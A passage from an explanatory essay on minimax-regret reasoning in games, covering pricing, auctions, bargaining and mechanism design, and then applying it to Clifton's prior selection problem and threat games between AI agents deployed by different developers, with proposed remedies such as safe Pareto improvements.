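The maximum regret is −ε ln ε for ε up to about 39 per cent. With ε at 10 per cent, this is about 0.23. The average price is then about 0.26, and the customer, who takes the lower of the two firms' prices, pays about 0.17 on average. Each firm earns about 0.08 instead of nothing, so the firms benefit from doubting each other. Even with ε at 1 per cent, the average price is nearly 0.05. Maximin firms would charge zero at any level of doubt, because the worst a rival can do is charge zero too.

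The sale always takes place in this market, but sometimes the firm with higher costs makes it. If one firm's costs are zero and the other's are 0.5, a doubt of 10 per cent leads the lower-cost firm to charge between about 0.53 and 0.76, and the higher-cost firm between about 0.53 and 1. These ranges overlap, so the higher-cost firm can undercut its rival.

With five firms, the average price depends heavily on whether a firm doubts its rivals separately or together. At ε = 10 per cent, separate doubts mean that all four rivals misbehave at once only one time in 10,000, and the average price is about 0.04. If a single doubt covers the whole group, the average price is about 0.54. Renou and Schlag report that prices above cost, and the spread of prices among sellers of identical goods, agree well with experiments and market data that Baye and Morgan published in 2004. Renou and Schlag compare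 general patterns and don't estimate ε, so the agreement can't show that doubt causes the spread.

*Compromise, Don't Optimize* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2020) studies firms that know each other's pricing rule but not each other's costs. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units from the cheaper firm, and unit costs lie between 20 and 40. A firm with costs of 40 charges 40. A firm with costs of 20 loses the whole market if its rival slightly undercuts it, but if its rival has costs of 40, the firm could have charged almost 40 and earned 1,200. A price of about 28.4 balances the regret in these two cases, with a maximum regret of 600. In this model each firm charges a definite price, and prices differ because costs differ.

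Half of 1,200 is a large loss, but a narrower range of costs reduces it. If costs are within 5 per cent of a midpoint of 25, maximum regret is about 6.6 per cent of the monopoly profit. Firms that choose quantities rather than prices lose less, because a small mistake in quantity changes the market price slightly, while a small mistake in price can lose every customer. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk calculate that when two firms choosing quantities know the height and slope of the demand curve to within 5 per cent, not knowing the exact curve costs each at most about 1 per cent of the monopoly profit.

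### Bidding in an auction

In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder faces the seller's pricing problem in reverse. Suppose it values the item at *v*, bids *b*, and has no idea what others will bid. If it wins, it might have won with a bid near zero, so its regret can reach *b*. If it loses, the winning bid may have been just above its own, so its regret can reach *v* − *b*. Bidding half its value makes these equal, so its maximum regret is *v*/2. It can cut this to *v*/e by drawing its bid at random, as the seller did with its price.

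Knowing that the best rival bid will be at least *L* raises the bid to (*v* + *L*)/2 and lowers the maximum regret to (*v* − *L*)/2. For instance, if *v* is 100 and *L* is 60, the bid is 80 and the maximum regret is 20. If bidders hold different views about *L*, the item can go to a bidder who values it less. A bidder who values the item at 100 and has no information bids 50, and loses to a bidder who values it at 80, believes *L* is 40 and bids 60.

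The number of competitors doesn't affect the rule unless it changes *L*. A Bayesian bidder that believes values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that everyone else believes this too, bids half its value against one rival and 90 per cent of it against nine. A regret minimiser that takes *L* to be zero bids half its value in both cases. Against nine such Bayesians, even a regret minimiser with the highest possible value, 1, would win only about one auction in 200, although its regret would never exceed 1/2.

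Doubt also lowers bids when bidders know each other's values. Two bidders who each value an item at 1 both bid 1 in the Nash equilibrium and gain nothing. Renou and Schlag show that when ε is 10 per cent, the bidders instead choose bids at random between 0 and 0.9, with an average of about 0.74.

Some experimental evidence supports regret-based bidding. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) examine auctions of several identical units, where each bidder places several bids. In an experiment by Engelmann and Grimm with two bidders and two units, people did not bid zero where Bayesian Nash equilibrium predicts they would. Kasberger and Woodward find that the bids that minimise maximum loss for a bidder with no information about rivals fit the data qualitatively better. They proposed this explanation years after the experiment, so they did not predict its results.

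### Bargaining when both sides have secrets

A bidder in an auction doesn't need to know what the seller wants, but in bargaining both sides have private values and each tries to influence the price. Linhart and Radner applied minimax regret to this problem in 1989. According to Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, Linhart and Radner turned the game into an individual decision by treating the other side's behaviour as a move of Nature.

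The approach is easy to apply in Nehama's model, where a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the item is worth *v* to the buyer and *c* to the seller, both between 0 and 1, and neither side randomises. If the buyer names *b* and the seller names a price near 0, they trade at about *b*/2, and the buyer has overpaid by about that amount. If the seller's price is just above *b*, trade fails and the buyer misses a gain of about *v* − *b*. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, so the buyer names 2*v*/3. By the same reasoning, the seller names 2*c*/3 + 1/3.

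The parties trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.8 offers 0.53 and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.60, so they don't trade, even though trading would give them a joint gain of 0.4.

The buyer and seller do better if each knows how the other's price depends on its value, as in Hyafil and Boutilier's equilibrium. The buyer then knows that even a seller with no use for the item will ask a price above zero, so it has less reason to fear overpaying and names a higher price. The seller lowers its price for the corresponding reason. The right-hand column gives the rules that are minimax best responses to each other.

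| | Other side's plan unknown | Other side's plan known |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer names | 2*v*/3 | 2*v*/3 + 1/12 |
| Seller names | 2*c*/3 + 1/3 | 2*c*/3 + 1/4 |
| Largest maximum regret of any buyer or seller | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Trade fails if the joint gain is below | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Share of possible gains achieved if values are evenly spread | 50% | 84% |

The rules in the right-hand column are a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for traders who believe that values are evenly spread and who know each other's plans. So in this case, dropping the prior doesn't change how the two sides bargain. Not knowing each other's plans makes them lose a third of the possible gains.

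### Offers made in sequence

Many negotiations proceed by offer and reply, so the side that replies can learn something from the offer. Hyafil and Boutilier's definition covers players who choose plans once, before anyone moves. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk extend the idea to games with several moves, in what they call a *perfect compromise equilibrium*. It works as follows:

- Each player starts with a set of priors instead of a single one. A player with no probabilities at all has one prior for each possible state, and that prior makes the state certain.
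- After observing a move, the player updates each prior separately with Bayes' rule, given the strategies that everyone follows in equilibrium. If a prior implies that the move could not happen, Bayes' rule doesn't apply and the definition allows any belief.
- The player then chooses the action, or mixture of actions, that keeps its largest loss as small as possible across the resulting beliefs. The loss under a belief is the best expected payoff available under it minus the expected payoff of what the player chose. The player takes as given what others will do and what it will itself do later.

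Every finite game has such an equilibrium if players may randomise. If every player has only one prior, this equilibrium is the same as perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the standard concept for games in which players learn from each other's moves.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk illustrate it with a used car. The seller knows whether the car is good or bad and decides whether to offer it at a fixed price. The buyer can pay for an inspection, which also costs the seller something. Suppose the price is 60, a good car is worth 100 to the buyer and a bad one nothing, and neither is worth anything to the seller. Suppose also that an inspection costs the buyer 5 and the seller 10. The owner of a good car then always offers it.

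A buyer who inspects a good car regrets the 5 spent on inspection. A buyer who takes a bad car without inspecting it loses 60, when an inspection would have cost only 5, so its regret is 55. If the buyer inspects with probability σ, its expected regret is 5σ for a good car and 55(1 − σ) for a bad one. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at σ = 11/12. The owner of a bad car gains 60 if the buyer doesn't inspect and loses 10 if the buyer does, so the owner offers the car only if the probability of inspection is below 6/7. Since 11/12 is higher, owners of bad cars stay out of the market.

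The buyer therefore keeps inspecting even though every car on offer is good. A Bayesian buyer who gave good cars any chance would work this out and stop, and bad cars would then return to the market. The compromising buyer doesn't stop because one of its priors is that the car is certainly bad. An offer is impossible under that prior, so Bayes' rule can't update it, and the buyer is free to keep suspecting that the car is bad. If it instead became fairly confident that the car was good, it would inspect too rarely to keep bad cars off the market. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk don't settle which beliefs are sensible after such an offer, and leave that to later work.

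In their model of bargaining, a seller and a buyer could trade an item that is worth the same unknown amount, between 0 and 1, to both of them. Each has consulted an expert who gives a range that contains the true value. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. One side's gain is the other's loss, and Milgrom and Stokey proved that Bayesian traders with a common prior won't trade in that situation, because each would take the other's willingness to trade as a bad sign.

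In the perfect compromise equilibrium, the buyer and seller sometimes trade. The buyer accepts if the price is no higher than the midpoint of its own range. A seller whose range runs from *x*₀ to *x*₁ asks for its midpoint plus (1 − *x*₁)/4 or for 1/2, whichever is higher. If the seller's range is 0.4 to 0.6, it asks for 0.6. If the buyer refuses, the seller may have missed a chance to sell an item worth only 0.4 for nearly 0.6. If the buyer accepts, it may have been optimistic enough to pay 0.8. Either way, the seller's loss is at most 0.2.

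A buyer whose range is 0.5 to 0.9 accepts the price of 0.6 because it is below the range's midpoint of 0.7. The buyer could lose up to 0.1 by buying, but could miss a gain of up to 0.3 by refusing. The two ranges together show that the item is worth at most 0.6, so this buyer can't gain. A buyer that also had the range 0.4 to 0.6 would have refused. Trade in this model therefore transfers money between the two sides without creating value, and depends on them having different information. The game also has an equilibrium in which nobody trades.

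### The mediator who writes the rules

The rules of a market affect how much value can be lost through caution. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk consider people who each offer a contribution towards a shared project, which goes ahead only if the offers cover its cost. Suppose three people face a cost of 90. If the organiser keeps any surplus, each person offers half of what the project is worth to them, so it fails if it is worth less than 180 to the group. If the organiser returns the surplus in equal shares, each offers three fifths, and the project fails only if it is worth less than 150. The most the group can lose when a worthwhile project fails, which is the project's worth minus its cost, therefore falls from 90 to 60.

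The person who writes the rules may also lack a prior, and several researchers have applied minimax regret to choosing the rules. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) does so for a regulator who knows neither a monopolist's costs nor the demand for its product. The regulator compares each policy's result with what it could have achieved with full information about the industry. For a seller with several bidders, *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions* (2022) finds that a second-price auction with a random reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept, gives the smallest worst-case regret.

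*Robust Price Discrimination* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a market designer who helps buyers by deciding what a seller learns about them, without knowing how much the seller values its own product. The designer can pick a possible valuation at random and release the information that would be best for buyers if the seller had that valuation. Its regret is then at most 1/e of the most that buyers could gain from a seller who places no value on the product. The same constant, 1/e, appears in the pricing problem.

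Hyafil and Boutilier describe a general method for finding such rules by computer. The mediator has an objective *f*(*o*, θ), such as the participants' total utility, which depends on the outcome *o* and their types θ. The participants report their types, either exactly or as a range. The mediator chooses a probability *p*(*o* | *s*) for each outcome *o* after each set of reports *s*, and minimises a cap δ subject to

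Σ over *o* of [*q*(*o* | *s*) − *p*(*o* | *s*)] · *f*(*o*, θ) ≤ δ

for every alternative set of rules *q*, and for all types θ and the truthful reports *s* that go with them. Further constraints ensure that truthful reporting minimises each participant's maximum regret, and that nobody would do better by staying out, even after learning everyone's type.

There are infinitely many alternative rules, so the computer can't check them all. It uses constraint generation instead, as for a single player's best response. At each step, it adds the alternative that would make the mediator regret its current rules most. It handles the constraints on truthful reporting the same way, finding the lie that would help a participant most and adding a constraint against it.

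The main example is a divorce in which an arbitrator must decide whether to give a painting to the husband, the wife or a museum, or have it burned. Each spouse cares about the painting either a little or a lot. A spouse who cares a little gets a utility of 2 from having it and 1 from seeing it in the museum, while one who cares a lot gets 100 and 50. Both types of spouse get 0 if the other spouse has it and −10 if it burns. The arbitrator wants the highest total utility and cannot use payments.

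If the arbitrator gave the painting to whoever claimed to care more, both would claim to care a lot. Tossing a coin gives nobody a reason to lie, but if only one spouse cares a lot, the average total is 51 when 100 was possible, a regret of 49. Hyafil and Boutilier's method finds the following rules.

| Reports | Painting goes to husband | Painting goes to wife | Painting burns | Arbitrator's regret |
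|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both care a little | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Only the husband cares a lot | 72.7% | 22.7% | 4.5% | 27.7 |
| Only the wife cares a lot | 22.7% | 72.7% | 4.5% | 27.7 |
| Both care a lot | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 10.9 |

The maximum regret is 27.7. The small risk of burning the painting discourages exaggeration. If a husband cares a little about the painting and his wife does too, he gets an average utility of 1 by telling the truth. Claiming to care a lot makes him more likely to get the painting, but the risk of fire brings his average back to 1, so he gains nothing by lying. For a husband who does care a lot, a loss of 10 is small next to a gain of 100, so he does much better by saying that he cares a lot.

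With payments, the arbitrator can avoid regret without burning the painting. The arbitrator gives the painting to the spouse who cares more, and charges a winner who claims to care a lot just enough to make a false claim unprofitable.

The choice of objective matters as much as the decision rule. If the arbitrator wants to raise as much money as possible and may not pay anything out, it charges about 55 for the painting when the buyer is a spouse who cares a lot about it, and its maximum regret is about 44.5. If it may also pay the couple, it can charge about 85 and reduce its maximum regret to about 15.2. Under this second arrangement, however, when both spouses care only a little, it burns the painting 69 per cent of the time and pays each of them about 6.6 in compensation. If it didn't, spouses who care a lot would pretend to care a little and hope to get the painting cheaply.

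Hyafil and Boutilier also tested auctions of one item to two bidders. A second-price auction gives the item to the bidder who values it most, so a mediator who cares about total utility has no regret. For a mediator who wants revenue, maximum regret is about 0.33 when each bidder's value could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. It falls to about 0.18 when the mediator can rule out 0 and 1. They suggest that a mediator could reduce its regret by asking bidders questions that narrow the range of their values before it chooses an outcome.

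## Does minimising regret prevent threats from being carried out?

A buyer and a seller who fail to agree usually keep what they already had, but if one side has made a threat, failing to agree can leave both worse off than if they had never met. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that AI agents could reach this worse outcome merely because they hold different priors. Threats are therefore a natural test for rules that need no prior, such as minimising regret.

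### The prior selection problem

Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats the deployment of AI agents as a game among their developers. Each developer chooses an agent and receives a payoff that depends on how all the agents behave. He assumes that each agent's objectives match its developer's exactly, so any conflict comes from how the agents interact rather than from a faulty agent.

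The agents will have private information about their payoffs and capabilities, and Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires a common prior over it. Clifton argues that agents from different developers won't share a prior, or even know each other's, unless the developers coordinate. He calls this the *prior selection problem*. He argues that a prior can be selected, even though it is supposed to be what an agent believes, because a computationally limited agent could reasonably hold many different priors, especially if its "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network.

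Experience may not make the players' priors converge. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a pot and a responder either accepts it or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the pot is worth 1 and a responder has always refused offers below 0.2. It may dislike unfair offers or be building a reputation for toughness. In his example, both explanations fit any number of past games equally well, but they predict different behaviour in a last game, where reputation is worthless. A responder that mainly dislikes unfairness would then refuse anything below 0.15, while one that mainly wanted a reputation would accept 0.05. A proposer that assigns 90 per cent probability to the reputation explanation offers about 0.05, and if that explanation is wrong, the responder refuses and both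 get nothing.

Minimising regret helps prevent refusals here. An offer of 0.05 risks losing a deal worth 0.85 to the proposer, while an offer of 0.15 risks offering only 0.10 more than necessary. A proposer that cannot randomise therefore offers 0.15, which both kinds of responder accept. A proposer that can randomise lowers its maximum regret further by offering 0.05 about one time in ten, which one kind of responder refuses.

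### A threat that may be a bluff

The threat game comes from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda (Clifton, 2020). A threatener demands resources from a target and can commit itself to doing harm if the target refuses. Without this commitment, the threatener would back down after a refusal, because doing the harm would leave it worse off than backing down. The target also decides in advance whether to give in.

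The agenda's game has only a committed threatener. The table adds a bluffer, which makes the same demand but cannot commit, so the target loses nothing by refusing. Clifton's post on priors describes such a type without giving it payoffs. Each cell lists the target's payoff first.

| Target's plan | Committed type threatens | Bluffer threatens | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
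| Refuse | −10, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both types threaten and the target believes with probability *p* that the threatener is committed. The target loses 5 if it gives in and 10*p* on average if it refuses, so it gives in if *p* is above 1/2. The threatener knows its own type, so its decision depends on what it thinks the target believes. If the target's *p* is 0.3 but the threatener thinks it is 0.7, a committed threatener expects the target to give in and makes the threat. The target refuses and the threatener does the harm, leaving the target with −10 and the threatener with −2, even though each reasoned correctly from its own beliefs.

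Clifton concludes that a common prior would always prevent threats from being carried out. Under the rule he proposes, the committed type threatens exactly when the shared *p* is high enough for the target to give in, so it never has to carry out a threat. But the result depends on the rule as well as the prior. If the shared *p* is 0.7, the game has two other Bayesian Nash equilibria. In one, the target always refuses and the committed type never threatens. In the other, the target gives in with probability 2/7, and the committed type threatens with probability 3/7 and carries out five threats in seven. If the shared *p* is below 1/2, the target refuses and the committed type makes no threats in every equilibrium.

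### Solving the game without a prior

Without *p*, the target still knows that the threatener may be either type, and in a minimax-regret equilibrium it also knows what each type plans to do. Let *g* be the probability that the target gives in and *x* the probability that the committed type threatens. The bluffer loses nothing by threatening, so it always threatens if *g* is above zero.

Refusing a committed threatener leaves the target 5 worse off than giving in, and giving in to a bluffer leaves it 5 worse off than refusing. If the committed type threatens with probability *x* and the target gives in with probability *g*, the target's regret is 5*x*(1 − *g*) against the committed type and 5*g* against the bluffer. These are equal at *g* = *x*/(1 + *x*), which is the target's minimax best response. The threatener faces only one type of target and knows its plan, so it has no regret to balance.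 The committed type's expected payoff from threatening is 5*g* − 2(1 − *g*), so it threatens if *g* is above 2/7 and holds back if *g* is below that.

If the committed type always threatens, the target gives in to half of its threats. That is above the 2/7 needed to make threatening worthwhile, so the committed type is right to threaten, and it carries out the half that the target resists. The target's maximum regret is 2.5.

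If the target never gives in, the committed type never threatens. A bluffer may still threaten, but the target loses nothing by refusing. Nobody has any regret, so this is also an ex post equilibrium.

The last possibility is that *g* is exactly 2/7, which leaves the committed type indifferent. Setting *x*/(1 + *x*) equal to 2/7 gives *x* = 2/5, so the committed type threatens in two encounters out of five and carries out five sevenths of those threats.

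In a safety-level equilibrium, the target maximises its worst payoff over types. This rule adds an equilibrium in which the target always gives in, so no threat is carried out but the target loses 5. If both types always threaten and the target gives in with probability *g*, it earns −10 + 5*g* against the committed type and −5*g* against the bluffer. The first is lower for every *g* below 1 and rises with *g*, so the target's best choice is *g* = 1, and threatening is then the best response for both types. Under minimax regret this isn't stable, because a target that always gives in has a regret of 5 against a bluffer and can halve its maximum regret by refusing half the time. Never giving in is stable under both rules. The safety-level rule also has a mixed equilibrium, with *g* at 2/7 and *x* at 1/6.

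If the players also don't know each other's plans, a target that minimises regret over every combination of type and action gives in with probability 1/2. A committed threatener has a regret of 2 if it threatens a target that refuses and 5 if it does not threaten one that would have given in, so it threatens with probability 5/7.

| Rule and outcome | Target gives in | Committed type threatens | Encounters in which the committed type carries out a threat | Target's payoff against the committed type | Target's payoff against a bluffer |
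|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched priors (0.3 and 0.7) | Never | Always | 100% | −10 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, frequent threats | 1/2 | Always | 50% | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Minimax regret, refusal | Never | Never | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, occasional threats | 2/7 | 2/5 | 29% | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Safety level, surrender | Always | Always | 0% | −5 | −5 |
| Safety level, refusal | Never | Never | 0% | 0 | 0 |
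| Safety level, occasional threats | 2/7 | 1/6 | 12% | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Minimax regret, plans unknown | 1/2 | 5/7 | 36% | −5.4 | −2.5 |

So minimising regret doesn't prevent conflict in this game, although one of its equilibria is entirely peaceful. When the committed type always threatens, the regret-minimising target does worse against it than a target that always pays. The regret-minimising target accepts those losses to pay bluffers less often.

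Larger stakes don't remove the problem. If the threatened harm were 100 instead of 10, the target in the frequent-threat equilibrium would give in 95 per cent of the time, and the committed type would carry out the remaining 5 per cent of its threats. The target's expected loss from that harm would still be 5, because the harm would be ten times as large but the target would refuse only a tenth as often.

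The conflict in these equilibria comes from randomising. If the target's plan is a definite action and the threatener knows it, the threatener never makes a threat that it would have to carry out. A developer could therefore forbid its agent from randomising, but then the theorem that guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game no longer applies.

The occasional-threat equilibrium under minimax regret also requires the target to fix its plan before it hears a threat. If the target decided afterwards, the frequency of threats would not affect its regret. Wrongly giving in and wrongly refusing would each carry a regret of 5, so the target would give in half the time, and the committed type would respond by always threatening.

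### Two developers, three equilibria

All of this assumes that both sides play the same equilibrium. Without a prior, developers can't disagree about *p*, but they can still disagree about which equilibrium their agents are in. The next table gives the share of encounters in which a committed threatener carries out a threat if each developer picks a minimax-regret equilibrium separately.

| | Threatener built for frequent threats | Threatener built for refusal | Threatener built for occasional threats |
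|---|---|---|---|
| Target built for frequent threats | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Target built for refusal | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Target built for occasional threats | 71% | 0% | 29% |

The target does best in the refusal equilibrium, where it loses nothing, while a committed threatener does best in the frequent-threat equilibrium, where it earns 1.5 on average instead of 0. If each developer builds its agent for the equilibrium it prefers, the threatener always threatens and the target always refuses, which is the worst combination. They get −10 and −2, as they did with mismatched priors.

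Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give a general warning that if each agent follows an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, together they may reach neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. They add that most AI research has focused on computing or learning some equilibrium, partly because its popular benchmarks include two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other.

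Training agents to play fairly may not prevent conflict. Clifton imagines two teams that each train a population of agents to play fairly among themselves. In his example, a repeated and lopsided game of Chicken, two arrangements could seem fair. Taking turns gives the players 1.75 and 0.5 per round, while another arrangement gives them each about 0.9. If the populations learned different arrangements, agents could cooperate within their own population but come into conflict with agents from the other, so testing one developer's agents in isolation wouldn't reveal the danger.

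Rohin Shah objected in the comments on the post that choosing a prior and choosing an equilibrium are both cases of not knowing everything about one's partner. He preferred this description because he thought talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that assume optimal agents and so fail in practice. He also said that results should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner, and that threats would never be carried out if everything were deterministic.

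The threat game supports him on that last point. It also supports his view that the two problems are related, since mismatched priors and mismatched equilibria lead to the same collision. Shah granted that the language of priors and equilibria has one benefit, which is that it shows formalising the problem doesn't make it go away. Clifton replied that this was a major benefit he had in mind. The distinction is also useful in practice, because developers who have fixed a disagreement about probabilities, by agreeing on a prior or by doing without one, might otherwise think they had finished.

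### Agreeing on a prior, a procedure or a better game

Clifton's post lists three remedies, each requiring less cooperation than the one before. The developers could build a single agent together. They could build separate agents that are jointly in an equilibrium they all consider good. Or they could agree only on how their agents will choose an equilibrium and a prior in the most dangerous encounters.

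Agents couldn't report their beliefs and average them, because the target could gain by misreporting. If the target reports 0.3 and the threatener reports 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the target has to pay. If the target reports 0 instead, the average is 0.45 and it pays nothing. Clifton suggests that developers instead agree in advance on a formula that scores how well each possible value of *p* fits the data that both agents have seen. The agents would then use the value with the best score. This prevents misreporting, but it requires shared data and an agreed formula.

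*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) extends the idea from the prior to the whole model of the situation. In its simulation, two agents each see a slightly different version of a game like Chicken. By default, each plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own version, and they collide a quarter of the time. Under the proposed method, they report their versions, average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. To discourage lying, each must refuse to cooperate if the other's report differs too much from its own, so even honest agents sometimes fail to agree. Clifton acknowledges that developers still have to coordinate on a prior and an equilibrium when they train agents to use the method.

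Agreement on a bargaining procedure has a similar weakness. In the agenda, Clifton describes an agent that commits to its threat only if the other side rejects a particular split of the prize. If both agents calculate the same split, each can prefer this arrangement to a contest of unconditional threats. The arrangement fails if they define a fair bargain differently or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently. He suggests making the arrangement less fragile by committing to a longer procedure, such as alternating offers.

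Later work tries to avoid choosing an equilibrium. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They look instead for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the game that leaves every player better off however the players would have behaved. To compare two games, they assume only that players ignore any action that is always worse than another and play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

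*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Before playing, both sides sign a binding agreement that sets what they will do and what they will pay each other after each outcome of a symbolic game. The agreement turns every original payoff *v* into *v*/2 + 2.5. Each side now gets −2 instead of −9 if they collide, and 4 instead of 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 3 instead of 1, and the other still gets 5. The agreement halves all differences between payoffs, so it also halves all regrets, and a player that minimises regret chooses as it did before. The two sides need not agree on how likely a collision is. They can still collide, but both lose less if they do.

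Clifton's agenda applies a similar idea, called a *surrogate goal*, to the threat game. The target acts as if it valued a further goal that it doesn't really care about, and ensures that the threatener loses slightly less by threatening that goal. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 and the target suffers no real harm. If the target still gave in half the time to a committed threatener that always threatened, the target's average loss would fall from 7.5 to 2.5. But the threatener must believe that the target will treat the new goal like the old one, and Clifton points out that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify.

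A third version relies on agents that can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Their principals prefer different times, but both would accept a third. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield, no meeting takes place. A program that can *renegotiate* switches to the third time if the two demands clash and the other program allows it.

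Unlike the agents in the threat game, these assistants have probabilistic beliefs about each other, which may differ. DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, each player prefers a program that secures at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. One assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. In the threat game with a committed threatener, these minimums would be −5 for the target and 0 for the threatener, instead of −10 and −2. That guarantee might encourage threats, because a threatener that loses nothing when the target refuses has no reason not to make them.

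These proposals require less agreement about beliefs but more ability to make and verify commitments. The examples also assume a shared description of the payoffs, which agents with private objectives may lack. If developers can agree on something simpler, a plan works better than a prior in the threat game. If both build for refusal, the committed type carries out no threats at any value of *p*, whereas a shared *p* of 0.7 still permits an equilibrium with conflict. The threatener's developer would prefer that both build for surrender, which earns it 5 instead of 0, so the two developers would have to bargain over the plan. Both would gain by settling on either plan before deployment, since the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2 in a collision.

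## What assumptions take the place of the prior?

The target in the threat game had no prior, but someone had to decide that its list of possible threateners would contain only a committed type and a bluffer. Critics of minimax regret argue that such choices affect an agent's decision much as a prior would. Some add that the agent might as well adopt a prior openly.

### The list of types

The buyer of parts offered a single price of 55 when it thought the seller's cost lay between 20 and 60. If it also allows for a seller whose cost is zero, its offer drops to 45, because it could now overpay by the full price. The drop is the same however rare such sellers are. A Bayesian buyer who thinks costs are evenly spread between 20 and 60 also offers 55, but giving a zero-cost seller a one-in-a-million chance would barely change that offer.

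Sellers with higher costs don't affect the regret-minimising offer, because the buyer's regret is largest when it only just misses a deal. A maximin buyer's offer depends on the highest cost on the list, so if that cost rises from 60 to 85, the offer also rises from 60 to 85.

A cautious developer might therefore put every conceivable objective on the list, which would leave little to predict. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 2, two travellers who care only about money both claim 2 in a minimax-regret equilibrium. Now suppose each thinks the other could have any utility function. For every claim from 2 to 100, some type of traveller will make that claim whatever the other does. A traveller who wants money must then guard against all these types, and if it can't randomise, any claim from 96 to 100 minimises its maximum regret. Knowing what each type would claim no longer helps it.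 An observer who doesn't know the travellers' types can't rule out any claim.

Worst-case reasoning has the same weakness. In the game where two people try to meet at one of four places, Nehama's formula implies that more than 56 per cent of combinations of plans are worst-case equilibria if each person has two types, and more than 96 per cent if each has four.

A regret minimiser needs a list of the counterpart's possible types, and the best defence of this assumption is that a Bayesian needs one too. A prior gives probability zero to any type its author didn't think of, so a Bayesian also assumes the list is complete, then adds probabilities. But those probabilities let the Bayesian include a strange type without letting it dominate the decision, whereas a regret minimiser must either ignore the type or guard against it fully.

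### An option that nobody takes

Regret depends on what else the agent could have done, so someone must also specify the set of available options, called the *menu*. The buyer of parts changed its offer when it gained a second supplier that it never used. Randomising doesn't prevent such changes. Suppose there are two states. Option *a* pays 6 in the first and 0 in the second, while option *b* pays 0 and 5. Option *c*, which may or may not be available, pays −20 and 9.

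| Option | Payoffs in states 1 and 2 | Regrets without *c* | Regrets with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 9 |
| *b* | 0, 5 | 6, 0 | 6, 4 |
| *c* | −20, 9 | not available | 26, 0 |

Without *c*, an agent that chooses *a* with probability *p* has an expected regret of 6(1 − *p*) in state 1 and 5*p* in state 2. These are equal at *p* = 6/11. When *c* is available, the regret in state 2 becomes 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and the two are equal at *p* = 2/11. The agent never chooses *c*, because its regret of 26 in state 1 is too large, but adding *c* raises the probability that the agent chooses *b* from 5/11 to 9/11. Adding an option that paid 2 in both states would not change the agent's choice, because that option is never the sole best choice.

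In state 1, this cuts the agent's average payoff from about 3.3 to 1.1, so a rival that knew the state could hurt the agent by making an offer the agent was bound to refuse. In state 2, the average payoff rises from about 2.3 to 4.1.

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, according to Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. That year, John Milnor compared several decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Three of these axioms distinguish minimax regret from maximin and from the rule that gives every state equal probability. Each axiom concerns a change to the problem, and the table shows whether that change can alter how a rule ranks the original options.

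| Change to the problem | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an option | No | No | Yes |
| Add the same bonus to every option in one state | No | Yes | No |
| Split one state into two with identical payoffs | Yes | No | No |

Each rule fails one test. A Bayesian agent with a definite prior passes all three, because it divides a state's probability when it splits the state. But it violates *symmetry*, the requirement that relabelling the states make no difference. An agent with no information about the states has no reason to treat them differently.

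Maximin also violates the *independence* axiom of expected-utility theory, which minimax regret satisfies. Suppose one option pays 1 in both states and another pays 0 in the first state and 4 in the second. A maximin agent prefers the first option. Now a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its choice or a third option that pays 4 in the first state and 0 in the second. Choosing the first option yields 2.5 and 0.5 on average, while choosing the second yields 2 in both states, so the agent now prefers the second. The coin toss gave it no information and affected both options equally. An agent that minimises maximum regret between the two prefers the second option in both cases.

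An agent without a prior therefore has to choose which kind of inconsistency to accept. Renou and Schlag accept menu dependence and cite experiments in which people's choices between two options depended on what else was available. These experiments are a reason to expect menu dependence in people, but they don't show that a developer should want it in an agent.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats the violations as the behavioural sign of ambiguity. An agent that maximises expected utility under a single prior never changes its ranking of the existing options when a new one appears, so an observer who sees a change like the one caused by *c* can infer that the agent isn't maximising in this way.

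### The prior inside the rule

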